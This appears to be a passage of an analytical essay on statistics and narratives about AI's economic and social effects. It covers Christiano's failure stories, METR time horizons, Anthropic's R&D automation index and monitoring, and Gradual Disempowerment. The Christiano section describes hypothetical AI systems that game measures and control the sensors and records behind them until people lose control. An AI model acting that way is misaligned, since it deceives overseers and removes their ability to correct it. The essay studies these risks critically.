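Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and the victims report all of them. Better street lighting would prevent 100, leaving 900 reports. If the town instead introduced a tedious reporting form, 300 victims might give up on it. The police would then have less information, and burglaries would rise to 1,100, but the town would record only 800. An AI system that picks whichever policy leads to the fewest recorded burglaries will pick the form. The more policies it can search through, the more likely it is to find one that lowers the recorded number without preventing burglaries.

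A town would probably notice, and could start surveying residents about burglaries. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. But as the economy becomes more complicated, people need AI to design the repairs too, and they judge its designs by something else that is easy to measure. Companies then increasingly raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces make people feel safer by concealing their failures. Countries that try to slow down fall behind, and looking prosperous is one of the AI systems' goals.

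People really do get richer for a while in this future, so well-informed observers can disagree about whether anything is wrong. There may never be a moment when everyone recognises that something has gone wrong, and Christiano called the result "going out with a whimper". Part II of the essay, about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, ends more suddenly.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagined a society that takes more care. "Outer" means that the fault lies in the goal developers train a system on, so the system can do exactly what its training rewarded and still cause harm. AI systems run factories, manage investments and handle defence, and people judge them by results. When a system's results turn out only to look good, developers improve its training, watch it for longer and use other AI systems to check on it. These measures fix the failures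 people find, but they also reward systems for failures nobody can find, and the surest way to avoid a bad report is to control the cameras, sensors and records behind it. For most of the story people's instruments show things going well, but by the end people have permanently lost control. Christiano described this as a future where alignment is harder than he expected, society copes better than he expected and the outcome is worse.

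In the Citrini memo, the official figures show the harm within about a year, but in Christiano's stories they may never show it, because the systems that cause the harm also keep the figures favorable. The dashboard then contributes to the failure, since people who rely on it keep rewarding whatever makes it look good.

A sceptic could reply that governments and companies have always chased flawed measures and that societies have survived it. Christiano accepts that the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. His argument depends on AI systems continuing to get better at pursuing such measures while human judgement stays about the same, and on people running out of independent checks. A survey of burglary victims is useful as long as no system gains anything by changing its result, and an insurer's record of claims might serve as another check. The two stories show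 how such checks could fail in an economy run largely by AI, but not that they would.

These stories are also awkward to tell through statistics. A scenario that used only published figures would show falling crime, rising profits and satisfied customers, and readers would think all was well. The writer also has to tell them what is really happening. Citrini Research can do this because its narrator is looking back from 2028, after the damage has become obvious. Christiano describes a world in which the damage may never become obvious to anyone, so the narrator has to know more than the people living in it.

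### When a measure runs out

A measure can also stop working without anyone gaming it, once the thing it tracks goes beyond the range it was built for. The research organisation METR estimates a time horizon for AI models. This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year. Forecasters like these figures because they put very different models on one easily understood scale.

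METR gives a model tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate. To estimate that length, it needs tasks long enough for the model to fail many of them. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate is close to or beyond the length of those tasks, and a few results can change it substantially.

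In 2026, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June it published an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol and said those figures were not robust either.

METR warned its readers, whereas in Christiano's stories the instruments keep giving good readings and nobody knows they have failed. But a warning can easily get lost when somebody copies a chart into a scenario. Readers might conclude that progress stopped if the line ends at 16 hours, or not realise that the writer is guessing if it continues upwards. Longer tasks would extend the scale, but they are expensive to make because METR needs to know how long skilled people take to do them, so somebody has to spend a month on a month-long task.

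## What does a shifting share of economic activity show, and what does it hide?

METR's time horizon became unreliable once models outgrew its longest tasks. A share of economic activity can't exceed its scale, because it always lies between 0 and 100 per cent. It also suits a story about a future without a climax, since it can rise from almost nothing to almost everything without a decisive event if one part of the economy grows faster than the rest for long enough.

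Suppose that people run production worth 99 units a year and AI systems run production worth 1 unit. Human-run output grows by 3 per cent a year and AI-run output by 40 per cent. After t years, the ratio between them is:

AI-run ÷ human-run = (1 ÷ 99) × (1.40 ÷ 1.03)^t

Since 1.40 divided by 1.03 is about 1.36, the ratio of AI output to other output grows by about 36 per cent every year. The AI share reaches 10 per cent after about 8 years, when the ratio is 1 to 9; 50 per cent after about 15 years, when the two outputs are equal; and 90 per cent after about 22 years, when the ratio is 9 to 1.

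| Year | Human-run output | AI-run output | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 8 | 125 | 15 | 11% |
| 15 | 154 | 156 | 50% |
| 22 | 190 | 1,640 | 90% |
| 30 | 240 | 24,201 | 99% |

On a chart, the AI share follows an S-shaped curve, rising by about a third of a percentage point in the first year and by nearly 8 points in the fifteenth. Both sectors grow at constant rates throughout, although a reader might take the steep part of the curve for an event. The chart also hides the acceleration of the whole economy, which people would certainly notice. The economy grows by 3.4 per cent in the first year and by 36 per cent in the year after the AI share reaches 90 per cent.

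The dates depend heavily on the AI sector's growth rate. If the sector grows at 20 per cent a year instead of 40, its share takes about 16 years to reach 10 per cent, 30 years to reach half and 44 years to reach 90 per cent. The starting share matters much less. At 40 per cent growth, starting at 2 per cent instead of 1 brings the halfway date forward by only about two years.

Real shares could also move in jumps. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for "crashing waves", sudden surges in AI's ability to do small sets of tasks, rather than a broad and continuous rise. They found little evidence of such waves in more than 17,000 evaluations by workers, covering over 3,000 text-based tasks. That supports the smooth curve for AI's abilities, but employers can still hand over work suddenly, for example when a rival's lower prices force a whole industry to automate in the same year.

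### Relative and absolute loss

In the two-sector example, the share of the economy run by people falls from 99 per cent to 10 per cent over 22 years. The loss is only relative, because human-run output nearly doubles in that time.

A reader can't tell from the AI share alone which kind of loss has happened. If human-run output shrank by 3 per cent a year and AI-run output grew by 32 per cent, the share would follow almost the same path and still reach 90 per cent in year 22. But human-run output would have fallen from 99 units to 51 instead of doubling.

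A relative loss can also become an absolute one when people compete for something in fixed supply. If both sectors spend the same fraction of their income on land, the human-run sector's share of the land falls from 99 per cent to 10 per cent, even though it can afford more of everything factories produce. People might also lose political influence if governments come to depend less on their work and taxes.

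### A share of what?

People can own a business without running it. In year 22 of the example, people could run a tenth of production and still own all of it, in which case they would receive the profits of the AI-run firms. Shares of output, income, ownership, tasks and decisions can all change separately.

In a hypothetical garden-tool industry, wages make up 60 per cent of income before the industry adopts AI agents, and purchasing staff earn 3 of those 60 percentage points. The industry then cuts two thirds of its purchasing staff, and the savings go to profits.

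| What people hold a share of | Before the agents | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks: orders that people place | 100% | 15% |
| Decisions: suppliers that people choose | 100% | Close to 0% |
| Income: wages as a part of the total | 60% | 58% |
| Output: production by firms that people manage | 100% | 100% |
| Ownership: firms that belong to people | 100% | 100% |

One journalist could report that AI now handles 85 per cent of purchasing, and another that labour's share of income has hardly changed. Both would be right, but a reader couldn't foresee the steel shortage in the fourth year from either figure. The shortage is dangerous because people have stopped making the purchasing decisions and no longer know the suppliers.

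The income figure changes because of who owns the agents. Firms own AI just as they own machines (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026, *AI and the Economy*), but it increasingly does work they used to pay employees to do. When an AI system takes over a task from an employee, the pay for that task goes to the system's owner or becomes a saving for the firm that uses it.

Most households may benefit little even from a human ownership share of 100 per cent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites estimates of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If profits replace wages, income shifts from a group that includes nearly every adult to a much smaller one.

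### When the human share vanishes and when it holds

The two-sector calculation assumes its growth rates and doesn't explain them. Growiec and colleagues ask what would happen to the human share if AI kept improving and no government intervened. They start from a production function, a formula that turns the things an economy uses into output:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is output and K is physical capital, including computers and robots. H is human cognitive work, and AI is cognitive work done by AI software. The function G combines the two kinds of cognitive work, which direct the machines. Growiec and colleagues assume that output requires both machines and cognitive work, that AI grows faster than human work, and that the pay for each input roughly follows what it adds to output. They don't specify people's preferences or the structure of markets, so the model predicts the direction of changes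 but not when they will happen.

Nearly everything about the human share depends on G. In the CES form, which Hanson also used to combine his growth modes, an exponent determines how easily one input can replace the other. Imagine equal amounts of human and AI work, each earning half of the pay for cognitive work, and let the amount of AI work grow 99-fold while human work stays the same:

- With an exponent of 1, the two are perfect substitutes. The combined cognitive work grows 50-fold, and people's share of the pay falls from 50 per cent to 1.
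- With an exponent of −1, each needs the other. The combined work doesn't even double, because people are the bottleneck, and their share of the pay rises from 50 per cent to 99.

Growiec and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, without their help. Because it can replace human work throughout the economy, the share of income that goes to human work tends to zero. In one version of this future, AI systems manage their own earnings and buy machines, while respecting human property. A human economy continues beside the AI economy, but grows so much more slowly that its share also tends to zero. Growiec and colleagues point out that the two economies could come into conflict over the planet's energy, land or minerals. If the AI systems then ignored human property rights, people's incomes would depend on what those systems chose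 to give them.

AI's own share of income tends to zero as well, although AI eventually does almost all the cognitive work. Software can run on whatever hardware exists, so cognitive work becomes plentiful and cheap, and the owners of computers and robots take nearly all the income. For that to happen, AI work must keep growing faster than the hardware. If the two grew at the same rate, as they do in the long run under the paper's baseline assumptions, hardware's share under the CES formula would be constant and below 100 per cent, though the human share would still tend to zero.

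The result for people is very different if even a small fraction of essential tasks needs a person. Workers then move to those tasks, and their work becomes the scarce input as AI makes everything else cheaper. Spending shifts towards whatever still takes human time, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. In the long run, human work earns all the income that doesn't go to physical capital and AI's share again tends to zero, whether people are needed for 50 per cent of tasks or 5 per cent. Before then, AI's share of income and the gap between rich and poor may both rise for a long time.

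The two-sector calculation leaves out falling prices, which are central to this result. If AI-run output became 25 per cent cheaper each year relative to human-run output, its value would grow by 5 per cent a year instead of 40. The AI share of the economy's value would then take about 125 years to reach 10 per cent, even though the quantity of AI-run output grew as fast as before. A scenario writer who treats growth in quantity as growth in economic share could therefore get the date wrong by a century.

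The two outcomes differ on whether some essential task will always need people. Laws can create such a task, as they do for the human supervisors in L Rudolf L's scenario, but competition from countries without such laws may remove it.

### Anthropic's index of its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of the share of its own AI research and development (R&D) that Claude does. It calls this R&D Automation Index a prototype. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the share that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. In the two-sector example, the AI sector's share takes almost 12 years to rise from 1 per cent to 26 per cent.

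An S-shaped curve through the two figures would reach 90 per cent by about February 2027. The fit is weak evidence for that date, because an S-shaped curve can pass through any two rising percentages. If some research tasks are bottlenecks, the share could level off well before 90 per cent.

The word "leads" comes from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database describing the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but its descriptions are too broad for tracking AI research. Epoch AI therefore listed more than 60 tasks done at an AI company, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result.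 At level 5 it does the task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI called its ratings "quite subjective" and asked for better methods.

Anthropic had its own models rate its work on this scale. The ratings drew on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, as Business Today noted in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model might give too much credit to work that looks like its own, or miss a correction a researcher made in conversation and never wrote down.

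The share of tasks above a cut-off can also exaggerate a change. If 99 of 100 equally weighted tasks are at level 3 and one is at level 4, a new tool that moves 25 of them from level 3 to level 4 raises the share that AI leads from 1 to 26 per cent, but raises the average rating by only a quarter of a level. The change behind Anthropic's 26 per cent may have been larger than that, but we can't tell from the figure alone. The share can hide a change too, since AI could go from level 1 to level 3 on every task without changing the share it leads.

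The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch AI notes that AI systems might not need to write memos for one another as human researchers do, so some tasks could disappear and be replaced by others. An index that keeps the old list would then count the automation of tasks that are no longer needed.

Reports on the index were sometimes unclear about what it counts. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D is at level 3 or above, a figure that includes the 26 per cent that Claude leads. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that Claude "also collaborates" on about 90 per cent of staff's work. Readers could easily take the two figures as separate amounts, although they would then add up to more than 100 per cent.

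Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much higher share, with Claude writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Writing code is only one part of research, and the amount of code is a poor guide to how much more people accomplish. The Decoder reported that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Although the 80 per cent and the 26 per cent are both shares of tasks, plotting them as one trend would make Claude's role appear to shrink between May and August.

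The share of decisions made by AI depends even more on what counts as a decision. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Its automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, and a second monitoring system sent about 50 cases a week to people. If every small step counts as a decision, AI made nearly all of them. But people could still have made most of the important ones, such as which projects to start, and Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

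Anthropic chose the records, the judges and the date of publication. It might benefit from a high figure, which makes Claude look capable to customers and supports the company's call to slow AI development, or from a low one, because faster automation brings stricter safety demands. These incentives are a reason to have someone else repeat the rating with the same records, though they don't show that the figure is wrong. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Anthropic thinks other laboratories could produce the index too, with outsiders validating the results.

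METR, working from outside Anthropic but with access to private data, investigated the company's research for 11 weeks. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (likely range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly to researchers' use of it as an assistant, and found that people remained in control. The share of tasks Claude leads doesn't show how much it speeds up research, because Claude could lead a quarter of the research without making it any faster.

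Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is far above the 1.9 from the benchmark trend, but the two figures needn't match, since the model is recent and the trend covers a year. Self-reports are also unreliable. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

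METR and Anthropic have also drawn different conclusions from Anthropic's data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public therefore can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions about the risk.

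## In what sense do markets and institutions act?

Few readers would find it odd that the subject of "Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report" is a company. People at Anthropic made the decision, and anyone who objects can complain to the company. "The market punished IBM" has the same grammar, but the investors who sold IBM's shares in February 2026 acted separately, so an objector has nobody to complain to.

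A sentence that says a market or institution acted can be shorthand for particular people. "The state withdrew from the town" may mean that an identifiable minister closed the courthouse and the tax office. The subject can also be a group agent, an organisation whose decision procedures let it hold aims and act on them as a unit. A central bank raises interest rates when its committee votes to, and the decision stands even if three members voted against it. Or the sentence can attribute aims to a process that nobody directs. "The market decided that coal was finished" usually means that many lenders and power companies each put their money elsewhere, and the mines closed.

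"The state withdrew from the town" can mean that the minister ordered it, that the cabinet adopted it as a policy, or that officials retired over forty years and nobody replaced them. Residents who want the courthouse back could petition the minister or campaign against the cabinet's policy. If the cause is unfilled posts, they may have nobody to petition and would need to change how the government pays for small courts.

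### Characters that are not people

The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur argued in *Time and Narrative* (1983–85, as dated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Ricoeur*, 2002) that the characters in a narrative are whoever or whatever it presents as doing things, and need not be individual people. A historian can give the role to a nation, a class or an institution. Ricoeur called these quasi-characters, and they qualify because people belong to them. When a historian writes that France feared encirclement, a reader can trace the fear, if only indirectly, to French ministers, soldiers and voters. Ricoeur read Braudel's book this way, with the Mediterranean as a collective hero that declines as power moves to the Atlantic.

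A quasi-character only has to work in a story. The philosophers List and Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), defend the stronger claim that some organisations really are agents, over and above the people in them. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises their three conditions, which are each necessary and together sufficient:

- The agent has representational states, such as beliefs about how things are.
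- It has motivational states, such as desires or preferences about how things should be.
- It can process both kinds of state and act on their basis.

An organisation that meets these conditions may still be only a summary of its members' opinions, but List and Pettit use voting puzzles to show that it can be more. Suppose the three directors of Dunmore Tools, the invented garden-tool maker, agree to adopt AI purchasing agents only if the agents will save money and the staff could take over in an emergency.

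| | Will the agents save money? | Could staff take over? | Adopt the agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote only on adoption, Dunmore rejects the agents. If they vote on the two conditions and follow the results, Dunmore adopts them, although two of the three directors think this is a mistake. If they vote on all three questions, the company holds that both conditions are met and still refuses, which contradicts its own policy. Dunmore therefore needs a procedure for reaching a consistent position, and that position may differ from what most directors believe. Predicting what the company will do requires knowing this procedure as well as the directors' views.

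Dunmore meets all three conditions. It has sales records and forecasts, a cost target, and a board that uses the forecasts to pursue the target. It also works as a quasi-character because its staff belong to it.

The market for steel could be a quasi-character in a history of the industry, since a reader can trace what happened in it to buyers and sellers, though they belong to it more loosely than employees belong to a firm. But it isn't a group agent. Steel prices carry information about how scarce steel is, which is arguably a kind of representation, but the market has no target price. If a government caps the price, some sellers may find a way round the cap, but each does so for their own profit, and no board decides how the market will respond, as Dunmore's board would if the firm needed another way to cut costs.

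Under idealised conditions, a competitive market behaves as if it had an aim, because it reaches the same result as a planner who maximises a weighted total of everyone's welfare, with more weight on people who have more money. These weights change whenever money changes hands. If half the money in a town passes from its residents to a mining company, the same market will start supplying fewer bicycles and more drills, even though nobody has given it a new aim.

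### The economy, culture and the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this thought to most of human society. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system tries to take power. They call a social system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, so an economy can be aligned without having any aims.

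People keep economies, cultures and states aligned partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that these systems have needed human work and thought to function at all. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Their example for the economy is a cup of coffee. Customers can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and the customers have money because they do useful work too. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI systems do the work, most of the money will no longer go to workers, and firms seeking profit will produce more for whoever has it instead.

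Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would make the change anyway. A firm that insists on human oversight will lose business to faster and cheaper rivals. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security contributions for human workers, but few such rules apply to AI. Finally, students and employers have little reason to invest in skills they expect machines to take over. Fewer people then have those skills, so firms need the machines even more.

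People in this economy might only fall behind in relative terms, but they could become worse off in absolute terms if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or if suppliers stop making some necessities because human customers have become a small part of the market. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified chart, inspired by an economic model, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. If that is right, rising wages on a trend dashboard would not rule out a later collapse.

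Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, habits and works of art as cultural variants that compete to spread. So far, every variant has needed human hosts. This limited cruel ideologies but did not prevent them, because a belief that ruined its holders tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on culture, so a variant could spread because machines reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people.

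Kulveit and colleagues offer Sydney as an early example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, an independent model, could show the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. They consider the actual harm small. The example supports only part of their claim, because people who found Sydney fascinating did much of the spreading.

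A culture can flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

The state has depended on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could supply the revenue, run the offices and do the policing. The state would then lose much of its reason to keep citizens content just as it became better at stopping protests.

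Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Their governments need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Norway shows that oil money need not have this effect. But Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens and needs their work, so its example is only somewhat reassuring.

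Retired people are a better counterexample. Most of them do little or no paid work, and many depend on the state for much of their income, but politicians in democracies try hard to please them because they vote. So a state can keep serving people whose work it doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, who have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. No country has had a population in which hardly anybody works, so we can't tell from this example how long votes alone would protect people.

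### How a loss spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence companies, governments and public opinion have on one another can work against people as well as protect them. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, so a healthy system may correct a failing one, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking. A company that earns more by replacing its staff with AI can likewise spend some of the profit lobbying against limits on AI, and laxer rules then let it replace more staff. This is a reinforcing loop, like the spiral of layoffs in the Citrini memo.

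A rescue can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy coffee, but they now depend on the state for their living, and the state no longer relies on their taxes. If it later cuts the payments, they can't threaten to stop working. A government that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens also gains more power over what they read and believe.

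Each system also faces its own pressure to adopt AI. Firms want lower costs, governments fear falling behind other countries, and many lonely people want a patient companion. A strong culture can't be relied on to compensate for a weak state, because AI may be weakening both at the same time.

There are also balancing loops, in which a change provokes a reaction that reduces it. For example, workers who lose their jobs can vote for limits on AI. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate which loops would be stronger, so their argument shows how people could lose influence rather than how likely this is. Much depends on timing, because voters have the most power while the state still needs their work, which is also when they have lost the least and have the least reason to act.

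Another objection is that people will own the AI systems and will stay in charge as long as the systems obey them. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough. The owner of a tool company may want to keep employing human buyers, but she may go out of business if her rivals have dismissed theirs. An obedient AI can only tell her how much keeping them will cost. The obstacle here is that the owners can't coordinate. Obedient AI systems might help them negotiate an agreement, and Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates that represent people's interests as a possible remedy.

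The other remedies include faster democratic procedures, taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the profit lost by following it. They also want better statistics, including AI's share of GDP, measured separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

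*Gradual Disempowerment* is written largely about systems, so a sceptic might suspect that its argument depends partly on wording that makes systems sound like actors. One way to check is to restate its claims in terms of the people, firms or machines involved. Two of its claims can be restated this way without losing anything important. Kulveit and colleagues write that markets might "optimize" for AI-driven activities, which can mean that firms earn more by selling to AI-run businesses than to people. Their claim that AI puts selection pressure on culture can mean that AI systems copy some texts more often than others.

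The claim that a state might seek its own survival at its citizens' expense is harder to translate. If the state is a group agent, we need to know which of its procedures would lead it to adopt that aim, and whether officials or AI systems would carry out those procedures. If it isn't a group agent, the explanation could be that states that spend less on their citizens defeat the others. A constitution might prevent a government from adopting the aim, but it wouldn't remove the competition between countries.

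A reader can trace "the economy wants engineers" back to employers and their customers. But Kulveit and colleagues think almost all economic activity might end up serving AI operations, even if people stay wealthy. A reader could hardly trace a similar sentence about that economy back to people. Historians could still use the economy as the subject of their sentences, but it would no longer meet Ricoeur's condition for being a quasi-character.

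### Later versions of the hypothesis

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual disempowerment as a flowchart for risk managers. In it, widespread use of capable AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive. Because no single AI system causes the harm, much of the risk management would have to happen after developers release their systems, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

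The flowchart is easier to use than the original argument, and a government could track each step with a statistic. But in the flowchart the harm comes from lost income, so a country could prevent it by giving everyone a generous income. Kulveit and colleagues would still worry about who controlled the payments.

The paper with the flowchart also describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions "until a critical event triggers a catastrophe". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss as related work, has a triggering event too. Such a trigger is hardly a climax if society has become so fragile that almost any other shock would have had the same effect. Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't need a trigger, because in it people can lose control without a collapse. By August 2026 there were enough gradual scenarios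 for *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) to criticise them as a class, on sociological grounds.

### Moloch

Kulveit and colleagues mostly avoid giving their systems a personality. Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, personified destructive competition as Moloch in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg used the name in his poem *Howl* for whatever in modern civilisation destroys people. Alexander uses it for situations in which everyone competes by giving up something they value, and all end up worse off.

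One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm lowers every farm's monthly profit by $1. If all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own pollution, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. If all the farmers do the same, they all earn nothing again.

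No farmer wants that result. Ginsberg attributes such results to a demon, Moloch. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, Alexander explains that nobody literally believes in the demon. He thinks the image is powerful because picturing somebody in charge makes it obvious how little the system resembles a person with a plan. A reader who looks for a villain finds only a thousand farmers with sensible reasons.

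The habit has spread on the forum LessWrong, where the page *Eldritch Analogies* collects essays that give impersonal forces the names of gods. As early as 2007, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared evolution to Azathoth, a "blind idiot god" from horror fiction.

A personified force can seem harder to resist than it is. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he appears to assume that people are completely selfish, and that things look better if they are only 95 per cent selfish. Farmers who are 95 per cent selfish would still pollute this particular lake. Suppose a farmer minds somebody else losing a dollar as much as losing five cents himself. Switching off his filter costs the other 999 farmers $999, which bothers him as much as losing about $50, and he still comes out $249 ahead. If the filter cost only $40 a month, he would keep it on.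 Slightly kinder farmers can therefore be enough, depending on the price of the filter, but a reader who pictures a demon has no reason to ask about that price.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Andrew Critch, discusses processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch advises against calling these processes agents, which he thinks would cause more confusion than it is worth. He recommends looking beyond the usual "cast" of characters in stories about the future for the control loops that keep the processes going. He doesn't entirely avoid the language of aims himself. He writes that competitive pressure doesn't "care" whether companies automate managers or engineers first, using quotation marks to warn the reader.

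In the fish-farm example, Critch's approach leads directly to a remedy. Farms switch off their filters because each gains $299, so an enforced fine of $400 a month would stop them. Unlike a demon, the process has no motive to find another way to poison the lake. The farmers do have motives, and some might bribe the inspector or move to a lake without fines. Alexander's image may therefore be better for showing people that there is a problem and warning them to expect resistance, but Critch's question about what keeps the process going is more useful for stopping it.

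### Prices that climb and prices that fall

Personification may also affect what readers expect to happen next. *Metaphors and the market* (Morris, Sheldon and colleagues, 2006) tested this with stock-market commentary, distinguishing agent metaphors, such as "the Nasdaq climbed higher", from object metaphors, such as "the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff". People usually explain an agent's behaviour by its lasting goals or character, so they expect it to continue. They explain an object's movement by outside forces, which may be gone tomorrow. Daily share prices roughly follow a random walk, meaning that today's direction doesn't help predict tomorrow's, so investors who expect a trend to continue are mistaken.

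In the first study, Cornell undergraduates looked at six days of Nasdaq prices, three rising and three falling. Some saw the prices in a chart and others in a table. A short comment on each day contained an agent metaphor, an object metaphor or no metaphor. The students then predicted the next day's closing price on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher), with 4 meaning no change. The results table shows how much higher their predictions were after rising days than after falling days. A student who thought the day's trend was irrelevant would score 0.

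| Comment | Prices in a chart | Prices in a table |
|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphor | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphor | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphor | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Agent metaphors made the students expect the trend to continue, a small but statistically significant effect. The paper reports 64 participants, but its statistical tests imply about 108, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The students may have reasonably thought that a commentator who writes "climbed" is confident about the trend. When they were asked what the commentator expected, the metaphors affected their answers even more than they affected the students' own predictions. Once Morris and colleagues took those answers into account, the wording no longer had a separate effect on the students' own predictions.

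Morris and colleagues reject this explanation because it would predict the same effect for charts and tables. They argue that a line on a chart looks like a moving creature, so people adopt the metaphor more easily. But the difference between charts and tables in the students' own predictions was too small to rule out chance. So there is better evidence that agent metaphors change expectations than for how they do it.

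The other studies were about when commentators use such metaphors. Morris and colleagues collected 1,454 descriptions of the main US share indices from *Business Center*, a CNBC business programme, in the first half of 2000. Of these, 569 contained agent metaphors and 433 contained object metaphors. The more an index had risen, the larger the share of agent metaphors (a correlation of 0.27) and the smaller the share of object metaphors (−0.33). The pattern was clearer when prices had moved steadily.

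Because the programme's commentators might have been used to rising prices after the long boom of the 1990s, Morris and colleagues repeated the analysis with 774 descriptions from the following winter, after a long fall in the market. Agent metaphors were again more common on days when prices rose, though the relationship was weaker. On days when prices fell steadily, "fell" and "tumbled" made up almost half of the descriptions.

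In the last study, Stanford undergraduates described charts aloud as if telling friends about the day. Some believed the charts showed the Nasdaq, and others believed they showed energy prices, which Californians wanted to fall because of recent shortages. Both groups used more agent-like language for rising lines, so the pattern didn't just reflect good news. The preference for agent metaphors on rising days appeared in three studies. The evidence for an effect on readers comes only from the first study, whose readers were students with no money at stake.

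Many AI scenarios combine the conditions that Morris and colleagues studied. They show steadily rising charts and describe them in language that implies effort and purpose, in which AI "masters" a task, automation "marches on" and data centres "devour" electricity. Such language isn't evidence that a trend will continue, but readers could come away more certain that it will than the evidence justifies. The comparison with share prices is limited, because many trends in AI have lasted for years and it is often sensible to expect them to continue for a while.

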